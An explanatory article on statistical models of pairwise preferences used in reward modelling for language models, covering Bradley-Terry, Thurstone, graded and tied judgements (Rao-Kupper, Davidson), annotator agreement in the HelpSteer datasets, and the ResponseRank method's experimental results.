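# Pairwise comparison models with ties, grades and numerical outcomes in preference learning

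## Comparisons, scores and the Bradley-Terry model

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that estimates how good things are from people's preferences between them. The things may be chess players, wines, handwriting samples or a chatbot's answers. Usually a judge looks at two options and picks one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a number for each option. The most common model is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It now plays a large part in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses, fit a reward model (a network that gives each response a number) to those choices, and then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers.

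A person who can only choose between two items can't report that they are equally good or that one is slightly better. Statisticians have built models that accept such answers, mostly by extending the Bradley-Terry model or Thurstone's older model from psychology, so we describe the basic Bradley-Terry model first.

### Why judges compare

People asked to mark items out of ten, rather than compare them, do not use the scale consistently. The psychologist Louis Thurstone noted in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that someone who looks at two handwriting specimens in a generous mood may see more excellence than usual in both. The mood would raise both marks but largely cancel out in the difference between them.

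Comparing can also be less work than scoring. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people want. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query.

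Comparisons that an analyst computes from a judge's marks can't contain more information than the marks, so asking people to compare is better only if they compare more accurately than they mark. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks in which marks were often significantly noisier per judgement than comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that when both methods use the same number of judgements, their worst-case errors scale in the same way with that number and with the number of unknowns. The choice therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is and how widely the true scores can range, and marks are better when people mark steadily enough.

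Neither comparisons nor scores are ground truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeler may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer. Two reasonable labelers may also disagree.

### From choices to scores

The model gives each option a score, a hidden number that nobody observes, and treats a judge's choice as a noisy reading of the difference between two scores. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores and d = s(A) − s(B) for the score gap. Then

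P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The S-shaped function on the right is the logistic function, written σ(d). It is the model's link function, which turns a gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

The formula is even simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a judge prefers A to B are exp(d), so adding gaps multiplies the odds. If judges prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1, even if nobody has compared A with C. This multiplication rule is a strong assumption, and the model assumes very little else. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) retraces how the statistician I. J. Good derived the formula from this rule in 1955.

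The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wrote down the same formula before Bradley and Terry, in 1928, to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. Glickman observes in *Introductory note to 1928* that neither the leading researchers of the 1950s nor Arpad Elo, whose chess ratings are based on the same model, cited Zermelo, and that they may not have known of his paper.

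Thurstone had proposed a similar model a year before Zermelo. He assumed that an observer's impression of a specimen varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that the observer picks whichever specimen looks better at that moment. In the simplest of his five cases, every specimen has the same standard deviation, and the gap between two specimens, measured in standard deviations, is √2 times the normal deviate of the observed proportion. For a 70% preference, the deviate is 0.52, so the specimens are 0.74 standard deviations apart. Replacing the normal curve with the logistic one gives the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar.

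Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The likelihood is the product, over all comparisons, of σ(winner's score − loser's score). With only two options, if k of n judges prefer A, its logarithm is

k ln σ(d) + (n − k) ln σ(−d).

This peaks where σ(d) equals the observed share k/n, which is to say at d = ln(k / (n − k)).

A reward model replaces the list of scores with a neural network. The network takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number s(x, y), the response's reward, which engineers usually read off at the final token of the text. With y⁺ for the response the judge preferred and y⁻ for the other, training minimizes

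loss = − average of ln σ(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this loss from the likelihood above, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes the underlying formula as the default objective for reward modelling on pairwise data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. For each labelled pair, the gradient pushes the two rewards apart with magnitude 1 − σ(d), where d is the preferred response's reward minus the other's. This magnitude is 0.5 when d = 0 and less than 0.05 when d = 3, but it never reaches zero.

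These formulas depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the scores' absolute values. Zermelo removed the equivalent freedom in his version by making the players' strengths sum to a constant, and Christiano and colleagues normalized their rewards to have mean zero for the same reason. Language models have more of this freedom because judges normally compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would leave the loss unchanged. A reward of 4 for a poem and 2 for a piece of code is therefore no evidence that the poem is better. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) give this warning in *ResponseRank* about data that compare poems with poems and code with code but never poems with code.

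The noise in the judges' choices sets the unit for gaps between scores. A gap of 1 means that judges pick the better option 73% of the time.

### What a binary label loses

A binary label records only which option a judge preferred, not by how much. Suppose ten judges compare A and B, and seven prefer A. The fitted gap is ln(7/3), about 0.85. Now suppose all ten prefer A, but each would have called it only slightly better if asked. The likelihood of a gap d is σ(d)¹⁰, which is 0.28 at a gap of 2, 0.94 at a gap of 5 and 0.9995 at a gap of 10. Because the likelihood keeps rising with the gap, the fitted gap is infinite, even though every judge saw only a small difference.

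Zermelo's method had the same difficulty with a chess player who wins every game. Lester Ford stated in 1957 the condition that data must meet for the estimates to be finite: however the options are split into two groups, some option in the second group must have beaten one in the first.

The usual remedy for the infinite gap is a prior, a starting assumption that extreme scores are unlikely. With a normal prior of variance 1 on each score, the estimated gap is about 2.1 for the unanimous panel and 0.7 for the split one. The unanimous panel's gap is now finite, but it still doesn't reflect how much better the judges found A. It depends on the number of judges and the width of the prior, and would be the same if all ten had found A vastly better.

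Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make this a general criticism of RLHF. In their example, two language models answer three prompts. The first wins on two prompts by trivial margins, and the second wins on the third by removing a critical medical error. Counting wins selects the first model, even though the second is better. They also prove that no algorithm given only binary choices can always select the most preferred model. However, the proof treats each preference as a fixed yes or no, so it does not apply to methods that infer the strength of a preference from how often judges disagree.

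For example, one pair of responses might differ only by an obvious spelling error, while in another pair one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Judges will choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so Bradley-Terry assigns both improvements the same importance.

### Whether binary choices already carry strength

A good reply to these objections is that, under the Bradley-Terry model, judges agree more often when the gap between two options' scores is wider, so the proportions of choices already reflect strength of preference. Kaufmann and colleagues set out this argument in an appendix, although their own method learns from outside signs of strength, such as how quickly a judge answered. The training loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model minimizes its expected loss by predicting the true choice probabilities,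 which requires getting the score gaps right.

Estimating a proportion requires repeated judgments of the same pair, but preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair, as Whitfill and Slocum stress. The reply is that a reward model can pool labels across similar pairs, because it fits every choice with one smooth function and so gives similar responses similar rewards. Suppose a thousand different pairs each set a curt answer against a fuller one, and judges choose the fuller one in 700 of them. A network that treats those pairs alike will settle on a reward gap near 0.85, about the same as if a thousand judges had compared a single pair and 700 had chosen the fuller answer.

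Kaufmann and colleagues have some evidence that this happens. On synthetic data, where they knew the true scores, they measured the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps. For a plain Bradley-Terry model, the correlation was clearly above zero in every setting. In one setting the choices had no noise, so the network could not have learned the sizes from disagreement and must have learned them from having to fit many choices with one smooth function. They add that strength learned this way can be weak and noisy, and that without regularization single labels could in principle push gaps towards infinity, as the unanimous panel does.

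The larger assumption is that the noise has the same spread for every pair. Bradley-Terry follows if a judge picks A whenever the true gap d plus a random error is positive, and the error has the standard logistic distribution for every pair. If the spread for some pair is κ times the standard one, judges prefer A with probability σ(d/κ), and the fit returns d/κ instead of d. A true gap of 1 with κ = 0.2 then looks like a gap of 5, and a true gap of 5 with κ = 5 looks like a gap of 1. Such differences in spread are plausible, since anybody can see a trivial spelling mistake, while a lay judge may well miss a dangerously wrong drug dose.

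Thurstone allowed for unequal spreads from the start. He expected ambiguous specimens to have larger spreads, and recommended the equal-spread case only for "rather coarse scaling". His more general cases estimate a separate spread for each specimen, but they need enough repeated judgements of each pair to yield a proportion, which preference datasets seldom have. He also warned about pooling judges when prejudices for or against particular features split the group. If seven judges want brevity and three want detail, a model fitted to their pooled judgements will show a weak preference even if every judge is quite certain.

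Random mistakes also distort the estimated gaps between scores. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people err at some constant rate however large the difference between the options. Under this assumption, the share of judges who choose the better option never exceeds 95%, so an uncorrected Bradley-Terry model fitted to those shares gives a gap of at most ln 19, about 2.9.

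There is little direct evidence on the shape of the noise. Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and found that the amounts were more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails, which they count as evidence against Bradley-Terry. But their distribution pools many different pairs, so it mixes real differences in quality with errors in judging any one pair. It also treats the stated amounts as measurements of the hidden gap. The spelling-error example is a more serious objection because it doesn't depend on the shape of the noise. If the spread of errors is similar across pairs, grades mainly reduce the amount of data needed. If the spread varies with the kind of difference, choice frequencies measure how easy a difference is to see, so judges have to be asked how large it is.

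### The signed outcome

An answer about size needs a notation. Let r(a, b) be the outcome of comparing a with b. It is positive if the judge found a better, negative if the judge found b better, and further from zero the stronger the judgement. Reading the same comparison from the other side flips the sign:

r(a, b) = −r(b, a).

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) build a family of models on such outcomes in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*. In one sentence they describe a positive r(a, b) as a win for b, but their formulas agree with the definition above, making positive outcomes more likely when a has the higher score.

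The sign rule is a convention for recording a single judgement. It does not imply that the same judge would give the opposite answer if shown the pair in the opposite order. Order matters in some settings, and chess models, for example, often include an advantage for playing white.

A binary label is the case where r is +1 or −1. A five-grade question might use +2 for "much better", +1 for "slightly better", 0 for "about the same", and the matching negatives, though nothing guarantees that judges mean "much" to be twice "slightly". Many training programs expect a number between 0 and 1 instead. If the largest possible outcome is R, the conversion and its reverse are

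y = (r + R) / (2R) and r = R(2y − 1).

The five grades become 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and swapping the options turns y into 1 − y. An outcome without an upper limit, such as a goal difference in football, has no R, so it can't be converted this way.

The conversion does not produce a probability, even though the new scale looks like one. A value of 0.75 can come from a single judge who found A slightly better, or from averaging the binary labels of four judges, three of whom chose A. If a developer uses 0.75 in the Bradley-Terry loss as a soft label, a target probability that A is better, the fitted gap is ln 3, about 1.1, in both cases.

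## What people are asked and what their grades mean

A label of 0.75 starts with a person choosing a phrase or dragging a slider, and its meaning depends on the choices that person had. Developers offer different numbers of grades, differ on whether to allow ties, and often discard some of the answers afterwards.

### The scales in use

When Meta collected preferences for its Llama models, annotators picked the better response and then graded it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the training of Llama 3 treated the top two grades as the same and discarded every comparison with a lower one, leaving only binary labels. A reward model trained this way learns little about how to score nearly equal responses because few such pairs remain in its training data, though the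 labels for those pairs may also be the least reliable.

Nvidia offered more grades in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets of chatbot responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) lists seven options. Three favour Response 1, from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" (coded −3) through "better" (−2) to "slightly better" (−1). Three more favour Response 2, from "slightly better" (1) to "much better" (3). The last, "Neither response is valid", is for pairs so bad that picking a winner is pointless. These codes have the opposite sign to r(a, b), so a −3 in Nvidia's files corresponds to r = +3.

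The codes run from −3 to +3, but annotators could not choose 0. Nvidia left out the tie to stop people from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for differences. Its guidelines tell annotators to prefer the shorter response when two are otherwise equal, so some "slightly better" labels are ties broken by length. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the same wording for 40,476 pairs of responses, which more than 6,400 people judged.

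Tournesol, the video-rating platform for which Fageot and colleagues developed their models, uses a much finer scale, a slider with 21 positions from −10 to +10. Contributors use it to say which of two videos the platform should recommend more often, which is a different question from which video is better made.

Papers from 2026 do not seem to follow a common standard. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, 20 people judged the same 600 pairs of app screens on four grades, from "A much better than B" to "B much better than A", with no neutral option. *The urban right to AI* describes 42,235 comparisons of images of public space, in which 18 participants moved a slider between −1 (strong preference for the left image) and +1 (strong preference for the right), separately for different criteria. In *MER 2026*, annotators compared descriptions of the emotions in a video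 and could choose a tie, but the organizers kept only the 380 of 1,000 samples on which annotators reached a consensus. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* introduces a set of 6,858 votes between pairs of websites, from which its creators removed all ties.

Ties can make up a large share of people's answers. Annotators for MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot responses, could report a clear preference, a slight preference or a tie. Kaufmann and colleagues found that 26% of the usable annotations were ties, which they also dropped.

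### Size, confidence and agreement

A judge who rates A "slightly better" than B may mean that A is only a little better, that A is probably better, or that a modest majority of people would prefer A. These often occur together, because small differences are hard to see, which makes judges unsure and leads people to disagree.

A grade can reflect the size of the difference between two answers, the judge's confidence about which is better, or the share of people who agree, and these can lead to different grades. Suppose a parent asks two chatbots how much of a medicine to give a small child, and the answers differ by a factor of ten. At least one answer is badly wrong, so the better one is much better. A judge with no medical training suspects the larger dose is wrong but is only 60% confident. A panel of similar judges might split six to four, while pharmacists would all agree. The right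 grade is "much better" if it reflects the size of the difference and "slightly better" if it reflects the judge's confidence. If it reflects agreement, it depends on who is on the panel.

A person can also be confident in a preference that many others don't share. For example, a reader may strongly prefer a free-verse poem to a rhymed one, and have no doubt about it, while knowing that half of all readers would choose the rhymed one.

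Nvidia's guidelines mostly define grades by the size of the difference between two responses. Annotators should choose "much better" if only one response is correct or only one follows all the instructions. "Better" covers, among other cases, a clear difference where the worse response is still appropriate. But "slightly better" is for differences that are "minor or a matter of personal preference", so it combines small differences with differences that people disagree about. Someone who finds one poem far more moving than another could reasonably choose either "slightly better" or "much better".

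Averaging over annotators also combines grades with different meanings into one number. Kaufmann and colleagues computed an agreement score for each MultiPref pair by counting a clear preference as 1, a slight one as 0.5 and a tie as 0, subtracting the total for one response from the total for the other, and dividing by the number of annotators. A score of 0.5 for A can come from four people who agree that A is slightly better, or from four who disagree about which response is better, with three clearly preferring A and one clearly preferring B.

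### Ordinal and interval scales

The phrases on a grading scale have a definite order, but the words alone don't determine how far apart they are. A scale that gives only an order is called ordinal. On an interval scale, equal differences between the numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity being measured. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30.

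Sums and averages depend on the distances between grades. Suppose chatbot X gives a much better answer than chatbot Y to one prompt, and Y gives slightly better answers to two others. If "slightly better", "better" and "much better" count as 1, 2 and 3, X leads by 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. If they count as 2, 2.5 and 3, Y leads by 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Both codings preserve the order of the phrases, so the wording gives no reason to prefer either one.

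Coding "slightly better" as 1 and "much better" as 3 assumes more than equal steps between grades. Because 0 means no difference, the codes also make one "much better" worth exactly three "slightly better" grades. Nvidia's guidelines give little reason to expect this ratio. "Much better" covers both a correct answer against a wrong one and a pair with major differences in readability and formatting, and few people would call those differences equally important.

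Some evidence suggests that the equal steps aren't far off. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale before comparing the two. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the overall preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. The ratings differed by one point in 58% of slight preferences, and by three or four points in 93% of strong ones. However, the ratings are also codes for an ordered scale, and the same people gave them shortly before the comparisons, so the match may show only that annotators were consistent. The comparisons did add some detail, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still had a consistent preference for one response.

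Liu and colleagues also doubt that five grades translate naturally into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives 0.75 a definite meaning, but it changes the question from how much better a response is to how many people would prefer it.

### How far annotators agree

Three to five people judged each pair in HelpSteer2, and their raw answers agreed only moderately. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their weighting penalizes each disagreement in proportion to the square of the distance between the two grades.

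They then cleaned the data. For each pair, they kept the three grades closest to each other and removed the pair if those three still spanned more than two points. For instance, grades of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is removed. The overall grade was the average of the three, rounded to a whole number. Kappa rose to 0.843, and to 0.878 once they had also removed pairs with an overall grade of 0. HelpSteer3 reached 0.890 after similar cleaning. These higher figures describe the published data well, but the cleaning selects for agreement, so they are a poor measure of how far people agree, and the 0.489 is a better one.

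Kappa also combines disagreements about direction with disagreements about size. A disagreement between "Response 1 is slightly better" and "Response 2 is slightly better" lowers kappa no more than one between "slightly better" and "much better" for the same response. The cleaning rules make it possible to separate the two roughly, though. Grades that favour the same response lie between 1 and 3, so they differ by at most two points, and the 10% of pairs that Nvidia removed for a wide span must all have involved a disagreement about direction. Among the remaining pairs, annotators can disagree about direction only with a mixture of −1 and +1, which always rounds to 0. Of those pairs, 22% had an overall grade of 0.

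In the remaining pairs, about 70% of the total, the three annotators with the closest answers agreed on which response was better. This figure overstates agreement, because among five people some three must always agree on direction. The rules also keep pairs with large disagreements about how much better the response is, such as when one annotator says "slightly better" and two say "much better".

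Response order may affect slight preferences most. HelpSteer2's overall grades favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Most of that gap came from "slightly better" grades, which went to the second response in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. Annotators may favour the response they read last, although stronger models may also have written more of the second responses.

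Whole groups of annotators can use a scale differently as well. HelpSteer3 has four parts, and their overall grades follow two distinct patterns:

| Data | Annotation company | Source of prompts | Most common grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general | Scale AI | WildChat | near −2 and +2 |
| HelpSteer3, science and mathematics | Scale AI | WildChat | near −2 and +2 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | near −2 and +2 |
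| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | near 0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | near 0 |

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the older ShareGPT prompts are easier and so produce smaller differences between responses. Neither explanation fits every row. Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2, where grades cluster near 0, and the code prompts came from ShareGPT. If the responses really differed less in some parts of the data, the grades correctly reflect that. But if the companies trained their annotators differently, a 2 from one project doesn't mean the same as a 2 from another, and a developer who pools the two datasets will treat a difference in annotator training as a difference in quality.

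### Inferring strength from answer times

Asking for grades takes annotators extra time, and people can misjudge how strong their preferences are. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, instead infers strength from information that a developer may already have, such as how long an annotator took to answer.

The drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, explains why a quick answer may indicate a large gap between the options. In this model, a person keeps a running total of noisy evidence, which rises when the evidence favours A and falls when it favours B, and answers once the total reaches an upper or lower limit. A wider gap makes the total drift faster, so the answer tends to come sooner.

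Many other things affect how long an annotator takes. Some people read faster than others, long responses take longer to read, and complicated tasks need more thought. Annotators may also stop to check facts, and Nvidia encouraged its annotators to search the web. Pairs in which one response is factually wrong, which should get "much better", could therefore easily be among the slowest. Annotators can judge spelling mistakes quickly.

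ResponseRank compares response times only within groups where they are likely to be comparable, such as one annotator's judgements of texts of similar length. If a quick annotator takes two seconds over close calls and a slow one takes six over easy ones, sorting all their answers together by time would rank the quick annotator's close calls as stronger preferences than the slow annotator's easy ones. Within a group, the method uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't need a formula linking seconds to differences in score.

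Training starts by writing every comparison in a group with the preferred option first, so that d ought to be positive. ResponseRank sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an artificial entry at the bottom, the anchor, with a gap fixed at 0. It then treats the sorted list as the result of a repeated draw, known as the Plackett-Luce model, in which each entry's chance of coming next is proportional to exp(d). For k comparisons numbered from fastest to slowest,

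P(order) = product over j = 1, …, k of exp(d_j) / (exp(d_j) + … + exp(d_k) + 1),

where the final 1 is exp(0), for the anchor. The training loss is minus the logarithm of this probability.

If three answers came after 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds and the reward model currently gives them gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, the three factors are 0.51, 0.51 and 0.62, and the probability of the observed order is about 0.16. With all three gaps at 0, it would be 1/24, or about 0.04. Training therefore pushes all the gaps above zero and the gaps for quick answers above those for slow ones. The anchor is needed to learn the direction of each preference. Without it, adding the same amount to every gap would leave the probability unchanged, so the model could fit the ranking with gaps that were all negative.

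A group with only one comparison has probability exp(d) / (exp(d) + 1), which equals σ(d), the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can therefore include comparisons with no recorded time by putting each in its own group.

### What ResponseRank adds in experiments

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on their synthetic data. Each training set had 50 comparisons in five groups, and the groups' simulated answer times had different scales, as if some annotators were slower than others. The table shows the percentage of new choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over 100 runs.

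| Method | No noise | Bradley-Terry noise | Drift-diffusion noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, choices only | 77.7 | 76.9 | 76.3 |
| ResponseRank | 82.1 | 80.8 | 77.7 |
| ResponseRank, all times in one group | 73.3 | 71.0 | 69.9 |
| ResponseRank, shuffled times | 69.0 | 67.3 | 67.2 |
| Regression on the times | 64.2 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

ResponseRank matched the accuracy of Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data and learned the sizes of the gaps better. The correlation between true and predicted sizes rose from 0.53 to 0.67 without noise, but only from 0.50 to 0.56 under drift-diffusion noise, which is probably the most realistic of the three. When ResponseRank pooled all the times instead of grouping them, it did worse than Bradley-Terry. Shuffling the times, which made them uninformative, lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points compared with ignoring them. Regression, which predicts the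 times from the gaps with a fixed formula, did slightly better than ResponseRank when all groups shared one time scale and that same formula had generated the times.

For the test on real data, Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MultiPref, using 30 random splits, and evaluated them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that doesn't draw on MultiPref. Plain Bradley-Terry scored 52.6%. ResponseRank scored 47.2% with answer times, about the same as with a random order (47.7%). The recorded time covered the whole annotation, including ratings for separate qualities and written justifications, which may have hidden any link between time and strength of preference. No result on language data yet shows that answer times help, though they might still help when annotators only have to choose.

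Asking annotators to grade their preferences as "slight" or "clear" did little better. ResponseRank scored 53.2% with these grades, a gain over Bradley-Terry that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). A third of the comparisons could not be paired with one that the same annotator had graded differently, so their grades had no effect on training.

Agreement between annotators worked best, at 55.6%. With this signal, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's final score using about 30% fewer pairs. That figure overstates the reduction in annotation work, because each pair's agreement score came from four annotators, while an ordinary dataset needs only one per pair.

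On held-out MultiPref pairs, even a model trained with the strengths in random order scored higher than Bradley-Terry (72.2% against 70.9%). But Bradley-Terry reached 74.2% when training stopped after two passes through the data instead of three. A gain on these pairs may therefore come from less overfitting rather than from learning about strength.

Kaufmann and colleagues then used the resulting reward models to train policies in simulated control tasks, such as teaching a jointed figure to walk. They derived preference strength from the true difference in return, which is much less noisy than any annotator's ratings. The policies generally improved, but with five runs per setting, the differences were often within the margin of error.

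## Models that allow ties

Judges often call ties when they are allowed to, but the Bradley-Terry model can't represent a tie because its probabilities for "A is better" and "B is better" add up to 1. An analyst can drop the ties, split each one between the two options, or use a model that allows them. The two classical models with ties come from Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970).

### Rao and Kupper: a threshold of perception

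Rao and Kupper kept the Bradley-Terry picture of a judge who perceives the true gap d plus a random error with a logistic distribution. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, retrace their reasoning. Some judges can't express a real preference because their "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect a small difference. So Rao and Kupper added a threshold, α. The judge picks A if the perceived difference is above α, picks B if it is below −α, and declares a tie if it falls in between. With θ = exp(α), this gives

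P(A preferred) = σ(d − α) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + θ exp(s(B)))

P(B preferred) = σ(−d − α) = exp(s(B)) / (exp(s(B)) + θ exp(s(A)))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α).

The last line is 1 minus the other two. The threshold α has the same unit as the scores, so a judge with θ = 3 disregards any perceived difference smaller than ln 3, about 1.1. Two equally good options tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is a third at θ = 2, a half at θ = 3 and two thirds at θ = 5. At θ = 1 the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Adding more cut points gives the threshold models for ordered grades.

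### Davidson: constant odds

Davidson started from a principle of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the odds of choosing A over B should equal the ratio of the two options' strengths. In the Bradley-Terry model that ratio is exp(d), and Davidson wanted it to stay exp(d) when judges may also declare a tie. He also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the other two probabilities, meaning the square root of their product. If 2ν is the constant of proportionality, the two requirements are

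P(B preferred) = exp(−d) P(A preferred) and P(tie) = 2ν exp(−d/2) P(A preferred).

Since the three probabilities must add up to 1,

P(A preferred) = exp(d/2) / D, P(B preferred) = exp(−d/2) / D and P(tie) = 2ν / D,

where D = exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν.

Two options with equal scores tie with probability ν/(1 + ν), so ν = 1 makes them tie half the time and ν = 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model. The parameter ν sets how common ties are relative to decisions, whereas α measures a distance on the score scale. Davidson's model is also a member of the generalized Bradley-Terry family, with three outcomes, −1, 0 and +1, if the scores are halved.

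### The same gap in both models

Chen and colleagues, who built both models into direct policy training, set θ = 3 and ν = 1, so that equal options tie half the time in each. With those settings, the models give these probabilities:

| Gap d | Model | A preferred | Tie | B preferred | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.0 |
| 1 | Rao-Kupper | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 4.4 |
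| 1 | Davidson | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Rao-Kupper | 0.870 | 0.114 | 0.016 | 53 |
| 3 | Davidson | 0.668 | 0.298 | 0.033 | 20 |

Bradley-Terry without ties gives the higher-scored item odds of winning against losing of exp(1) ≈ 2.7 at a score gap of 1 and exp(3) ≈ 20 at a score gap of 3. Davidson's model preserves these odds when ties are allowed, but Rao and Kupper's model doesn't.

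The case d = 1 shows why. Bradley-Terry gives A a win probability of 0.731 and B 0.269. Davidson's model multiplies both by 0.53 and assigns the remaining probability to ties. Rao and Kupper's threshold turns close calls into ties, and when A is better, most of B's wins are close calls. B therefore loses 59% of its wins, while A loses only 35%.

Among untied judgements, Davidson's model keeps the Bradley-Terry property that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Rao and Kupper's model does not, so data could distinguish the two, given many judgements of the same pairs and a good number of ties. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, fitted both models to the 2008 National Football League season, which had only one tied game. Both tie parameters were close to their no-tie values,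 and none of the 32 teams' fitted strengths differed by more than 0.11 between the models.

### Dropping ties or counting half a win

Many developers avoid the question by dropping ties and fitting Bradley-Terry to the rest. Others count a tie as half a win for each option, which is the same as giving it a soft label of 0.5. The effect depends on how judges really produce ties. For a true gap of 1 and the settings above, with unlimited judgements of a single pair, the fitted gaps would be:

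| How judges produce ties | Ties dropped | Ties as half-wins |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Dropping ties causes no bias if Davidson's model is right, because the remaining judgements follow Bradley-Terry exactly. But it exaggerates the estimated gap between the two options if Rao and Kupper's model is right, because ties then replace a larger share of the worse option's wins than of the better option's.

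The 0.50 in the table reflects only a change of unit. When ν = 1, Davidson's probabilities factor into σ(d/2)² for A, 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2) for a tie and σ(−d/2)² for B. These are the probabilities that result from asking two independent Bradley-Terry judges, who each see a gap of d/2, and recording a tie if they disagree. Fitting Davidson's model with ν fixed at 1 therefore gives exactly twice the scores of half-win coding, whatever the data, so the ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps are identical. The unit matters if a developer later weighs the reward against a penalty for departing from the reference policy, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

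When an analyst estimates ν instead of fixing it, Davidson's likelihood also multiplies each option's score by its number of wins plus half its number of ties. Yan notes that when every pair meets equally often, the model ranks the options in the same order as a league table that gives two points for a win and one for a tie.

Dropping ties also loses evidence that the two items are close. Suppose ten judges compare A and B, five prefer A and five call it a tie. Without the ties, A has won every comparison and the fitted gap is infinite. Methods that use the ties give a finite gap. Half-win coding gives ln 3, about 1.1, Rao and Kupper's model gives about 1.3 with θ = 3, and Davidson's gives 2.2 with ν = 1.

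This works only because the tie parameter is fixed. Estimating it from the same ten answers makes the estimated gap infinite again, because a very large gap combined with a very strong tendency to tie predicts half wins, half ties and no losses. To fix this, Yan adds a small constant to both sides' wins for every pair that has been compared. He proves that unique, finite estimates then exist in both models exactly when the comparisons link all the options together and the data contain at least one tie. Without any ties, the estimate of the tie parameter would keep moving towards its no-tie value.

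### How much bias do hidden ties cause?

Most preference datasets don't let people declare ties, so any ties are hidden among the choices. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate what this does to a reward model. They assume that judges follow Rao and Kupper's model and flip a fair coin when they would have called a tie. The chance that the data record A as the winner is then P(A preferred) + ½ P(tie), the same as in half-win coding. Setting this equal to σ(d̂), where d̂ is the gap that Bradley-Terry fits, gives

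d̂ = d + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−d))].

The logarithm has the opposite sign to d, so the fitted gap is too small. The error never exceeds ln((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.51 at θ = 3 and 0.96 at θ = 5. Small gaps shrink by a larger percentage. At θ = 3, a true gap of 1 shrinks by 23% to 0.77, and a gap of 5 by 10% to 4.5. The order of any two responses stays the same.

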